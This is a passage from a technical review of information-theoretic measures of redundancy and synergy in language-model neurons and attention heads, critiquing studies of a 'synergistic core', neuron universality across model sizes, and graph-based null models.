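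An Ω of zero is ambiguous in larger groups, because redundancy and synergy can cancel. For example, if three of six neurons form an exclusive-or and the other three are copies of one another, unrelated to the first three, Ω is zero even though both patterns are strong. Adding TC and DTC instead of subtracting them gives the S-information, which is 6 bits for this group and zero for six independent neurons. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) recommends reporting a measure of strength like this alongside O-information.

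These measures don't require a target, but they all require the joint entropy of the group, which is hard to estimate for more than a few neurons.

### Splitting information about a target

Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that several sources carry about a target. With neurons A and B as sources and T as the target, it has four parts: redundancy (Red), information unique to A (Un_A), information unique to B (Un_B) and synergy (Syn). They must satisfy

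I(A;T) = Red + Un_A

I(B;T) = Red + Un_B

I(A,B;T) = Red + Un_A + Un_B + Syn

There are three equations and four unknowns. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

Syn − Red = I(A,B;T) − I(A;T) − I(B;T)

Mutual information therefore determines the difference between synergy and redundancy, but not the amount of either. In the agreement example, neither neuron carries any information alone, so if no part can be negative, redundancy must be zero and synergy must be 1 bit. In most cases, more than one set of values is possible, so a researcher has to add a definition of one of the parts.

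A common choice is minimum mutual information (MMI):

Red = min{ I(A;T), I(B;T) }

This measure of redundancy assumes that any information the less informative neuron carries about the target is also carried by the other neuron. That gives the largest redundancy the equations allow without making any part negative and, because the difference between synergy and redundancy is fixed, the largest synergy too. Riedl and Rosas trace the measure to *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) and call it standard for Gaussian variables, but warn that it may not suit other kinds.

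### Why the definition of redundancy is disputed

Suppose A is on for plural subjects, B is on for the past tense, and the two are independent and equally often on and off. The target is the combination of both properties. Each neuron carries 1 bit about it and together they carry 2, so synergy must equal redundancy. Two very different decompositions fit:

| | Redundancy | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergy |
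|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate contributions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second seems more natural, because each neuron supplies a different fact. Williams and Beer's original measure gives the first, and this example was one of the main early objections to it. But Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, explain why intuition doesn't settle the question. Statistical measures normally ignore how outcomes are labelled, so we could rename the four combinations w, x, y and z. The target is then a single variable with four values, and its labels don't show which part belongs to A and which to B.

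Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best one. A better formula cannot resolve all of the disagreement. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three desirable properties cannot all hold together, although any two can. Each extends a basic property of ordinary information theory, and one of them is that no part of the decomposition is negative.

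The choice of definition affects the numbers in simple cases. If the target is on only when two independent neurons are both on, MMI gives 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas get 0.31 bits for the same case with a stricter definition, which counts the most information about the target that a signal can reveal without revealing anything about either neuron alone. Studies of language models also use different definitions. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), for example, starts from a definition of unique information instead of MMI.

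### Following information through time

*Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) extends PID to two variables that change over time. The quantity to divide is the information that their current values carry about their next values:

I(Aₜ,Bₜ ; Aₜ₊₁,Bₜ₊₁)

Information can be redundant, unique to A, unique to B or synergistic now, and it can take any of these four forms at the next step, which gives 16 parts. The two that matter here are persistent redundancy, which is information that each variable holds on its own at both steps, and persistent synergy, which is information available only from the pair at both steps. For example, two neurons might switch on and off at random but always match or always differ. Neither neuron alone predicts anything, but whether they match now determines whether they will match next, which is 1 bit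 of persistent synergy.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, write out the calculation based on MMI, and their formulas have a side effect. Consider two completely unrelated units. Each carries c bits about its own next value and none about the other's. For any future target, the synergy of the two current values is their joint information, minus their separate amounts, plus their redundancy. This gives:

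- synergy about both next values: 2c − c − c + c = c
- synergy about either next value alone: c − c − 0 + 0 = 0
- synergy about what the two next values share: c − 0 − 0 + 0 = c

The last line is c because the formula takes the smaller of two amounts of information, regardless of whether they concern the same thing. Adding the first and third quantities and subtracting the second once for each unit gives a persistent synergy of 2c. The method therefore counts all the information these units carry about their future as persistent synergy, even though the units are unconnected. The other parts cancel, and some are negative. If the units were exact copies, all of the information would be persistent redundancy. Two units can therefore have a high synergy score simply because they change slowly and independently.

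### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this decomposition to models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families. In most of them the units were attention heads, but in DeepSeek V2 Lite they were experts. The procedure was as follows:

1. Give the model 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars, and let it generate a 100-token response to each.
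2. At every token, record the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector.
3. For every pair of heads, calculate persistent synergy and persistent redundancy, and average them over the prompts.
4. Average each head's values over all the pairs it belongs to.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first.

Each head's score is its synergy rank minus its redundancy rank, both counted from the lowest. In a model with 100 heads, a head that ranks 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy scores 70. The average score per layer formed an inverted U in every model. Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were the most redundant.

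The pattern was absent at the start of training in Pythia-1B and appeared gradually, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce it. The middle layers may have learned to combine information, but training could also have made the output norms there more persistent or less correlated with those of other heads, and either change could raise the score. A suitable null model, which the paper doesn't report, would pair each head's recording with another head's recording from a different response. Any synergy left in those pairs would come from the separate behaviour of the heads.

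The study's definition of redundancy is also somewhat uncertain. The methods section gives Williams and Beer's original measure, but Riedl and Rosas report that the study used MMI, and Rosas co-wrote both papers. For two unrelated units that are each on half the time and never change, both definitions give the same redundancy about the pair's next values, so switching definitions would not remove the problem.

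Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also built graphs from the pairwise values. The redundancy graphs had higher modularity, and the synergy graphs had higher global efficiency, which means that short paths of strong links connect most heads. They note that studies of the human brain found the same contrast. Part of this contrast may come from the measures themselves. If two heads are both strongly correlated with a third, they must be correlated with each other. This favours tight clusters in a redundancy graph, while synergy has no such constraint.

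### What removing and training the core showed

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the ranking identifies important heads by removing heads from most to least synergistic and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They kept the original model's response as the context so that early differences in wording would not accumulate. Removing heads in this order changed the probabilities more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads also reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, more than adding noise to random heads did. Adding noise to the most redundant heads had the least effect.

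They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning on MATH problems, updating only half of the attention heads. Training the most synergistic half improved accuracy the most, with an effect size (Hedges' g) of about 1.4 compared with a random half and about 5.0 compared with the most redundant half. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the variation between runs, with a correction for small samples, so a value of 5.0 means the difference was large relative to that variation, but not necessarily large in percentage points.

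Each condition had only five runs, so the effect sizes are imprecise. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0 to 2.8 against random heads and 2.5 to 7.5 against redundant heads. The researchers also reported the best of six checkpoints for each run, judged on the same benchmark. The three conditions didn't differ significantly with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked solutions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised training mainly leads the model to memorise information, which any head can store, but they didn't test this.

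All of these experiments are confounded by layer. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so comparing them with the most redundant heads also compares the middle of the network with its ends. A better test would compare high-ranking and low-ranking heads within the same layer. As in Han and colleagues' ablations, the damage from removing a set of heads could also be just the sum of the effects of removing each head separately.

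### Why the curves cannot show a trend with size

The study measures heads and experts, not neurons, so its results don't show how redundant or synergistic any group of neurons is. It reduces each head's output to its length, so two heads can have identical recordings while writing completely different information to the residual stream. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and leave the MLPs to future work.

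They also cannot show whether larger models are more synergistic. Suppose the average synergy of the heads ranges from 0.01 to 0.02 bits in a small model and from 0.1 to 0.2 bits in a large one. If the heads fall in the same order in each layer, both models get the same ranks. To plot the models together, the researchers then applied min-max scaling:

scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

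Normalisation makes every model's curve run from 0 to 1, whatever its original range. Pythia-1B's training curves are normalised too, so they show when the inverted U formed but not whether total synergy increased.

Riedl and Rosas recommend using ranks to compare models because ranking within each model limits the effect of differences in entropy. Units with more variable activity have more entropy, which alone can make them appear more synergistic. Researchers studying the effect of size would also need to report the absolute values, divided by the total information and compared with a null model for each size.

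### A second study with the same method

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the same inverted U in Qwen3-8B-Base, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The most synergistic heads were in layers 11 to 23. Removing them did far more damage than removing redundant or random heads.

This adds a new dataset but doesn't independently check the method. Zhang and colleagues also used the norms of head outputs, the same two parts of the decomposition and a similar ranking, so any artefact of the measure would appear in both studies. Both abstracts contain the words "middle layers exhibit synergistic processing while early and late layers rely on redundancy". The first version of the March paper doesn't cite the January study.

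Zhang and colleagues also compared the direction of each layer's update with the residual stream it was added to, which doesn't require information decomposition. Early and late layers mostly reinforced the existing vector, while middle layers added new directions or partly cancelled old ones. This is evidence that the layers do different things, but it doesn't show whether heads cooperate.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that the separation between synergistic and redundant heads appears abruptly as tasks become harder. They compared two sets of science questions and found the heads mixed together on ARC-Easy but in two clusters on ARC-Challenge. Two levels of difficulty are too few to distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one. The claim also fits poorly with the January study, which found a synergistic core with prompts as easy as correcting "He go to school every day".

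The size of the ablation effect is hard to interpret because the paper reports that performance falls by up to 400% but doesn't define the measure. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure must refer to something else.

### Triples of attention heads

Pairs cannot reveal whether three heads hold copies of the same information or form a pattern like exclusive-or. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, measured triples in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT, and in TinyLlama. The theory behind the measure comes from game theory, but after several simplifications it reduces to entropies:

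pair value = Hᵢ + Hⱼ − Hᵢⱼ

triple value = Hᵢⱼ + Hᵢₖ + Hⱼₖ − Hᵢ − Hⱼ − Hₖ − Hᵢⱼₖ

The value for a pair of heads is their mutual information, and the value for a triple is their O-information with the sign reversed, so a negative triple value means redundancy. All the triple values Bouchaffra calculated were negative, which the paper presents as evidence that heads in early layers are redundant in groups of three.

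The pair values suggest a different explanation. In BERT nearly all of them were 6.215 nats, and the natural logarithm of 500 is also 6.215. Bouchaffra used 500 mathematics problems and recorded, for each head, the sequence of positions that received the most attention. Such a sequence is long, so nearly every problem produces a different one. If all 500 are different, a head's estimated entropy is ln 500, and so is the joint entropy of any pair or triple. The pair value is then

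ln 500 + ln 500 − ln 500 = 6.215

The same overestimate occurs when bins are so fine that every token gets its own bin. Any two heads would get this value, whether or not they are related. The small deviations also fit this explanation. If four pairs of problems happened to give matching sequences in one head, the value would fall to 6.204, the exception the paper mentions.

The same explanation accounts for the triples. If one head has entropy h and every other entropy in the formula is ln 500, the triple value is −h. In GPT-2, head 1 has a lower entropy than the others, and its pair values are as low as about 5.4. The reported value for heads 0, 1 and 2 is −5.403, which is consistent with it being the negative of head 1's entropy. A triple like this cannot be positive, so the consistent sign is no evidence about how the heads interact. Shuffling the problems separately for each head would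 leave the values almost unchanged, which would confirm this.

The pruning results don't support the conclusion either. Bouchaffra scored GPT-2's heads using single-head entropies and pair values. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38. But when joint entropies are stuck at ln 500, the scores mostly rank heads by their own entropy, so the method would remove heads whose attention pattern varies little between problems. That may be a reasonable way to prune, but it requires no information about triples.

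### Emergence as synergy

Riedl and Rosas argue in their October 2026 paper that researchers should stop using "emergence" and "synergy" loosely. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts jointly carry synergistic information about a relevant outcome. They apply this criterion to attention heads, groups of AI agents and people working with AI. It can be tested in a single system and doesn't depend on how researchers score performance, unlike the test of whether a benchmark score jumps suddenly as models grow.

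One of their tests could be applied directly to a neuron group. Let V summarise the group, for example as its average activation, and compare how well V and the individual neurons predict V's later value:

Ψ = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊ₗ) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊ₗ)

where l is the number of steps ahead. A positive value indicates that the whole predicts its future better than the sum of its parts. A negative value is inconclusive. Suppose V carries 1 bit about its later value and each of ten neurons carries 0.3 bits. Then Ψ is −2, but the neurons may all carry the same 0.3 bits, which the formula subtracts ten times, and there could still be synergy among them.

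A complete decomposition is impractical for groups of realistic size because the number of parts grows from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and about 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable with six or more variables. They suggest calculating only selected parts, combining results from small subsets, using a summary such as O-information, or sorting heads into a few functional modules and treating each module as one source. The last option would suit neuron groups, but the result would depend on how the researcher formed the groups and summarized each one as a number.

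Riedl and Rosas also list problems that apply to the January study, their main example of synergy inside language models. Rankings based on pairs cannot detect synergy among three or more units. Synergy is what remains after subtracting several large estimates, so errors accumulate, and simple estimators are biased upward, which inflates it. Synergy in recorded activity also doesn't show that the units interact causally. Riedl and Rosas still describe the synergistic core as causally necessary for complex tasks, based on the ablations, which don't separate the effect of synergy from that of position in the network.

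The criterion may be too easy to meet. Its "only if" wording makes synergy necessary for emergence, but Riedl and Rosas treat positive synergy as sufficient when they discuss human–AI teams. If it is sufficient, the two neurons that each add 1 to an output would count as an emergent system. Comparing the measured synergy with the amount that simple addition would produce could exclude such cases.

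In grokking, a network suddenly begins to solve new examples long after it has memorised its training data. Riedl and Rosas expect the O-information of the network's internal representation to switch from positive to negative during that jump. They also suggest that more capable systems tend to shift from redundancy towards synergy, but their table of design choices doesn't predict whether synergy rises or falls with model size. The table lists greater depth as increasing synergy and greater width as reducing it, with no source for either effect, and larger models in a family are usually both deeper and wider.

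## Making models of different sizes comparable

Neuron 512 in a small model doesn't correspond to neuron 512 in a large one, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If we swap two neurons in an MLP, along with their rows of W₁, their biases and their columns of W₂, the layer's output stays the same. Two copies of a model trained from different random starting points therefore have similar neurons in different positions, if they learn similar neurons at all. Models of different sizes don't have matching layers either. Pythia-70M has 6 layers of 2,048 neurons, and Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 16,384.

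Researchers can compare models of different sizes by running them on the same text. They can match neurons with similar activations, compare how the models group the same texts, test whether inputs grouped together in one model also form a group in the other, or compare summary statistics such as average mutual information.

### Matching neurons by their activations

Counterparts should be easiest to find between models that differ only in their random starting point. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), using five versions of GPT-2 at each of two sizes. For each neuron in one version, they measured correlations over 100 million tokens, took the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four versions, and averaged the four values.

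The highest of thousands of correlations is usually well above zero even when a neuron has no true counterpart, and it tends to rise with the number of candidates. The researchers therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them, and subtracted the highest correlation they found from the original one. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

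| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.3% |

The number of neurons cannot fully explain why the share of universal neurons differs between the two GPT-2 models in the table. Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small, but its share of universal neurons is about the same as GPT-2 medium's.

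Even under these favourable conditions, more than 95% of neurons had no close counterpart. The universal neurons also had unusual inputs, which were mostly negative with occasional large positive values, whereas the inputs of other neurons were close to Gaussian. Mutual information measured only among matched neurons would therefore describe an unrepresentative minority.

Matching neurons between model families is harder because their tokenizers split text differently. Dravid and colleagues match neurons across families by keeping pairs that are each other's best match. To compare activations, they use only the token boundaries that both tokenizers share. If one tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "inter", "pret" and "ability", and the other into "inter" and "pretability", the common pieces are "inter" and "pretability". They then average each neuron's activation within a piece, so a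 neuron with an activation of 0 on "pret" and 4 on "ability" gets a 2 for "pretability". Averaging can blur brief activations. Comparing sizes within one family avoids the problem if all the models use the same tokenizer, as they do in Pythia.

### Comparing groupings

Two models could organise what they learn in the same way without having matching neurons. The adjusted Rand index and adjusted mutual information compare two ways of dividing the same items into groups, so researchers can apply them to texts or tasks given to both models, rather than to the neurons, which differ between models. For example, a researcher could compare the groups of texts that ULCMOD finds in two models, or the clusters of tasks that rely on the same neurons within each model.

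The adjusted Rand index counts pairs of items:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings. M is the average of A and B, where A is the number of pairs together in the first grouping and B is the number together in the second. E, the value of S expected by chance for groups of these sizes, is AB divided by the total number of pairs.

Suppose a small model divides eight texts into two groups of four, and a large model splits each of those groups into two pairs. Then A is 12, B is 4 and S is 4. There are 28 pairs in total, so E is 1.7, M is 8 and the index is 0.36. This score is low even though the two groupings are consistent, with the large model's only subdividing the small model's.

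Adjusted mutual information applies the same correction to the mutual information between the two sets of group labels:

AMI = (I − E) / (average entropy − E)

In the example, the large model's label determines the small model's label, so I is 1 bit. The two sets of labels have entropies of 1 and 2 bits, which average 1.5, and random groupings of the same sizes would share 0.43 bits on average. The adjusted value is (1 − 0.43)/(1.5 − 0.43), or 0.53. Without the adjustment, unrelated groupings would appear related. This error is greatest when groups are small, so it could create a false trend if larger models divide the same texts into more groups.

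The uncertainty that remains about each model's groups when the other's are known shows whether the large model split existing groups or rearranged them. Neither score makes this distinction. Here, a text's group in the large model determines its group in the small model, but knowing its group in the small model leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its group in the large one. If the large model had rearranged the texts, some uncertainty would remain in both directions.

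### Carrying groups of inputs to larger models

Another approach is to find groups of inputs in one model and test them in others. Gordon, Baker and colleagues did this with tokens in context in *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), starting from Pythia-14M. They estimated how each model component, such as an attention head, would respond if a given token became slightly more common after a given context. To do so, they sampled many small changes to the weights and measured how the effect of a component's changes on overall prediction error varied with the error on that token. Each token in context then has a list of responses, one per component. Tokens that the model predicts in similar ways should have similar lists.

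They linked each of 780,000 tokens to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched the graph for sets with low conductance:

conductance = weight of edges leaving the set / total edge weight at its members

In the earlier graph of six neurons, one edge leaves the French group and its members' edge counts sum to seven, so the group's conductance is 1/7, or about 0.14. A small random set in a large graph has a conductance near 1, because almost all its edges lead out of it. Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters, including separate ones for the asterisk as a multiplication sign and as a marker for italics. The clusters therefore don't depend only on which token appears.

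To test the clusters in each larger model, they kept the same tokens in each cluster, rebuilt the graph from that model's responses and recalculated the conductance. The clusters' conductance remained below 1 in all five larger models (31 million to 1.4 billion parameters), while that of random sets stayed at about 1. The larger models therefore also tend to respond similarly to the tokens within a cluster.

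Comparing clusters with random sets is a weak test, though, because many clusters consist of a single token, such as the opening bracket in function calls, and a model may respond similarly to all opening brackets. A stricter test would compare each of these clusters with random sets of occurrences of the same token. Running the test on untrained models would also show how much of the coherence comes from the tokens alone.

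Searching for clusters from scratch in each model gives what looks like the opposite result:

| Pythia model | Components | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 32 | 510 |
| 31M | 56 | 358 |
| 70M | 56 | 254 |
| 160M | 158 | 311 |
| 410M | 410 | 241 |
| 1.4B | 410 | 249 |

The number of clusters could decline even if larger models had no less structure. Gordon and colleagues suggest that their sampling works less well in larger models and that distances become noisier as the number of components grows. In a control experiment, they sampled weight changes from random noise, without accounting for how the changes affected the model's error, and found only 288 clusters in Pythia-14M. Measuring one model less well can therefore reduce the count almost as much as a hundredfold increase in parameters.

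Applying clusters from small models to large ones also cannot reveal patterns that only large models learn. Because the clusters consist of inputs, they can stay coherent even if the neurons that respond to those inputs are organised quite differently.

### Averages over all pairs

Summary statistics need no matching, but the most obvious one, average mutual information over all pairs of neurons, can change even when the groups themselves don't. Suppose a model has 100 neurons in groups of ten. Two neurons in the same group share 0.2 bits, and neurons in different groups share nothing. Of the 4,950 pairs, 450 are within groups, so the average is 0.2 × 450/4,950 = 0.018 bits. Now suppose a larger model has 1,000 neurons, also in groups of ten, with the same mutual information within and between groups. Of its 499,500 pairs, 4,500 are within groups, so the average is 0.0018 bits.

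The average has fallen tenfold because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of pairs within groups. For n neurons in groups of size g, it is

average = 0.2 × (g − 1)/(n − 1)

A steady average can be just as misleading. If the larger model had ten groups of 100 neurons, its average would be 0.020 bits, close to the small model's average, even though each group would be ten times as large as the small model's.

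Sampling the same number of neurons from each model doesn't solve the problem. A random sample of 100 neurons from the larger model with groups of ten still has an expected average of 0.0018 bits per pair, and it contains only about one neuron from each group. Averaging only over pairs in the same group gives 0.2 bits for both models, but this relies on the grouping method working equally well in both. We can also add up each neuron's mutual information with all the others, which gives 1.8 bits per neuron in both models.

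That sum also includes the estimation bias from every pair. With on/off counts from 10,000 independent tokens, the bias is about 0.00007 bits per pair, but over the 524,000 neurons of Pythia-6.9B it adds up to nearly 40 bits per neuron. The researcher has to subtract the shuffled-control value from each pair's estimate before summing.

### Recordings of real neurons

Something similar happens in the brain. In *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity*, Lynn, Yu and colleagues (2024) analysed a recording of 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, an area involved in memory and navigation. They treated each neuron as on or off in each video frame, which gave about 70,000 samples. Pairs of neurons shared only 0.00029 bits of mutual information on average, and just 9% of pairs shared a significant amount. A few pairs shared far more than the average.

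To measure the importance of the strong pairs, they linked the neurons in a tree, a graph without loops. A tree of N neurons has N − 1 links, and the information it captures about the population is the sum of the mutual information of those links. The best tree captured 26.2 bits, or 14.4% of the entropy the neurons would have if they were independent. A random tree would capture about 0.43 bits on average (1,484 links × 0.00029 bits per link).

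Lynn and colleagues then started from each neuron in turn and added its nearest neighbours in order of distance. As the population grew, average mutual information fell because distant neurons share less information. The fraction of entropy captured by a random tree shrank towards zero, while the best tree captured a growing fraction. The trend in the average would therefore have misled anyone interested in the strongest relationships.

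In the example with groups of ten, by contrast, the best tree links the members of each group with nine edges of 0.2 bits, which makes 0.18 bits per neuron at either size. In the mouse, the larger populations included strong partners that the smaller ones had left out. A complete recording of a small language model leaves out no partners, and a larger model is a different network, not a larger sample of the same one. The mouse data therefore show why researchers should report the strongest links as well as the average, but they don't predict what happens as language models grow.

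### Neurons that are rarely on

Mutual information can also be low because neurons are rarely on. Dividing it by the smaller of the two neurons' entropies corrects for this. Two neurons that only turn on together then score 1, no matter how rarely they do. The weakly related pair from the first section scores about 0.2.

The normalised value is unreliable for very rare neurons. If two neurons are each active on only one token out of 10,000, and it happens to be the same token, they get a perfect score. Requiring a minimum number of active tokens prevents this, as long as the minimum is the same for every model size.

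In their study of universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues instead expressed each property of a neuron as a percentile within its layer. This helps compare one kind of neuron with others across models. But the average percentile in a layer is always near 50, so percentiles cannot show whether all the neurons have changed together.

### Width, depth and training

Larger models are usually wider and deeper, and the added depth reduces the share of neuron pairs that are in the same layer. That share is about a sixth in a model with 6 layers of equal width, and about one in 32 in a model with 32 layers. If neurons in the same layer share more information than neurons in different layers, the average over all pairs falls with depth even if nothing else changes. It is fairer to measure pairs within single layers and match the layers by relative depth, so that layer 3 of 6 corresponds to layer 16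 of 32. This assumes that deeper models spread the same sequence of processing over more layers. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's best match in another version of the model tended to be at a similar depth, but all the versions had the same number of layers.

Comparing Pythia models can help separate the effects of width and depth. The 410-million-parameter and 1.4-billion-parameter models both have 24 layers, but the second is twice as wide, so this comparison varies only width. The 1-billion-parameter model is as wide as the 1.4-billion one but has only 16 layers, so comparing those two mainly varies depth.

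Models of different sizes can also differ in how much training they receive per parameter. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 per parameter for the 70-million-parameter model and 43 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. A difference between them could therefore reflect how thoroughly each was trained rather than its size. One remedy is to compare models at equal loss, using a checkpoint from when the larger model predicted text only as well as the finished smaller one. But that checkpoint comes from early in the larger model's training, when its neurons may still be changing. In T5, the ranking of individual neurons stabilised only after about 75% of training. A trend is therefore more convincing if it appears in both the finished models and the loss-matched ones.

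Differences between model families are harder to correct for, because training data, tokenizer and design all vary together. Even when every model is run on the same text, one family may have trained on similar text and another may not. It is safer to measure the trend within each family and then check whether it recurs in others. Each size also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two models of different sizes may differ no more than two runs of the same size.

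### Graphs of different size and density

Modularity and other graph measures depend on how many nodes a graph has and how densely they are linked. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004) that random graphs can have high modularity purely by chance. *Universal lower bound for community structure of sparse graphs* (2023) finds that some of this modularity doesn't depend on chance. It cites a proof that any large graph has a modularity of at least about 2/d, where d is the average number of edges per node, unless some nodes link to a sizeable fraction of the graph. With an average of ten edges per node, the minimum is about 0.2.

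In random graphs, modularity falls roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the average number of edges per node, according to *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (2018). If a researcher links the 1% of neuron pairs with the highest correlations in each layer, each neuron has an average of about 20 edges in a layer of 2,048 neurons and about 164 in a layer of 16,384. If those edges were random, modularity would be nearly three times lower in the larger layer.

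*Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory* (van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer, 2010) describes a different drawback of fixing the number of edges per neuron. This method counts noise as edges when a network's connections are weak overall, and leaves out real edges when they are strong.

*When are networks truly modular?* recommends comparing a network with a randomised version in which every node keeps its number of edges. Repeatedly picking two edges and exchanging their endpoints produces such a version. *Network-based brain computer interfaces* (2020) divides the measured value by the average over many randomised networks. But dividing can itself create a trend, as van Wijk and colleagues found for the clustering coefficient, the probability that two neighbours of a node are linked to each other.

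A ring in which each node is linked to its ten nearest neighbours has a clustering coefficient of 0.67 at any size. In a random graph with ten edges per node, the coefficient is about 0.10 for 100 nodes and 0.01 for 1,000. Dividing the ring's coefficient by the random graph's gives about 6.6 for the small ring and 67 for the large one, even though both rings have the same coefficient. Subtracting the random value gives 0.57 and 0.66, a much smaller difference.

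The problem also appears in real data. The small-world index is a network's normalised clustering coefficient divided by its normalised path length. For one set of human brain connections, van Wijk and colleagues obtained an index of 1.84 when they divided the brain into 66 regions and 7.84 when they divided it into 998. Their simulations suggested that the number of regions didn't explain the whole difference, and merging regions may also change the network's structure. They tested several other corrections, but none was completely unbiased. A claim about language models is therefore stronger if it holds under several thresholds and more than one correction.

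### Null models at every size

Randomising the edges does not account for how the researcher built the graph. Correlation graphs, like the redundancy graphs of attention heads, tend to contain tight clusters that randomised edges would not reproduce. *Evolving networks in the human epileptic brain* (2013) describes a proposal to run the whole analysis on artificial recordings instead. For a language model, the equivalent could be shuffled activations or the activations of an untrained model of the same size.

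The untrained model is important because width alone can change mutual information. Suppose the input to a layer varies equally in all d directions. The correlation between the inputs to two neurons then equals the cosine of the angle between their rows of W₁. For random rows, the squared cosine averages 1/d, so the Gaussian formula gives an average of roughly

1/(2d ln 2) bits

If inputs varied equally in all directions, average mutual information before training would be 0.0014 bits for a width of 512 and 0.00018 bits for a width of 4,096, an eightfold fall. Real inputs vary more in some directions than others, so the actual fall has to be measured, using several random initialisations at each size.

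Dravid and colleagues used both kinds of control for their neuron matches. They found few matches in untrained networks, with no steady trend across sizes. When they shuffled the positions in one of two trained models, only about 20 to 100 matches remained at each size, again with no steady trend. Researchers studying mutual information within neuron groups need the same controls, and they need to find the groups again for each one, because searching more neurons can produce stronger groups by chance.

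## How neuron populations and networks change with size

As language models grow, more of their neurons have a counterpart in other models, but these neurons make up a smaller share of the total. Dravid and colleagues found this by matching individual neurons. Other researchers have compared models of different sizes by the weights between neurons, similarities in neuron activity, and the effects of removing neurons.

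### Shared neurons

Dravid and colleagues call neurons that recur in separately trained models Rosetta Neurons. To find them, they ran two models of similar size from different families on the same set of about 10 million tokens. They kept only the pairs in which each neuron correlated more strongly with the other than with any other neuron in that model. They set no minimum correlation, so matched neurons may be only weakly correlated.

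They repeated this with larger and larger pairs, from models of about 100 million parameters up to OPT-30B and Qwen2.5-32B, and fitted a power law:

R = cN^α

Here R is the number of matches, N is the average number of neurons in the two models, and c is a constant. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families. Since it is below 1, R grows more slowly than N:

| Exponent | Shared neurons after N grows tenfold | Their share, relative to before |
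|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 50% |

The exponent would be lower for parameters than for neurons, because the number of parameters grows faster. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-6.9B, for example, an exponent of 0.6 for neurons is equivalent to about 0.5 for parameters.

The power-law fits are very close, with R² around 0.99, but each curve has few points: six pairs of Pythia and OPT models, five of OPT and Qwen2.5, and three of Pythia and GPT-2. A power law has two adjustable parameters, so it will fit almost any three counts that rise steadily. The agreement between families is better evidence than any single fit. The number of neurons that match across three families also follows a sublinear trend.

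Untrained networks and shuffled token positions, the two controls from the previous section, produced few matches and no steady trend, so a larger pool of candidates doesn't explain the growth. The controls are less informative about the falling share, which could partly come from duplicates. If two large models each contain several near-copies of a neuron, some copies will have a best match that itself matches a different copy better, and the count will miss those copies. Dravid and colleagues tried a looser rule that lets each neuron have several candidate partners. It gave more matches, but the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1, so duplicates probably aren't the whole explanation.

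Whether the number of matching neurons grows with model size may depend on how close a match has to be. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues counted a neuron as universal only if it correlated with its counterparts much more strongly than expected by chance. By that standard, GPT-2 small had about 1,500 universal neurons and GPT-2 medium about 1,200, although the medium model has 2.7 times as many neurons. The share of matching neurons fell with size in both studies, but under this stricter rule the number fell too. Two sizes are too few to settle the question, but applying a minimum correlation to Dravid and colleagues' matches would test it over a much wider range of sizes.

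None of this measures groups of neurons within a model. Two models could have equivalent groups even if no neuron in one resembled any neuron in the other, because the same computation could be divided differently among the neurons in each group. Dravid and colleagues similarly warn that Rosetta Neurons do not show everything two models have in common.

### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share with a mathematical model of superposition, in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. Its assumptions are:

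1. The network represents more features than it has neurons. The feature ranked r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1.
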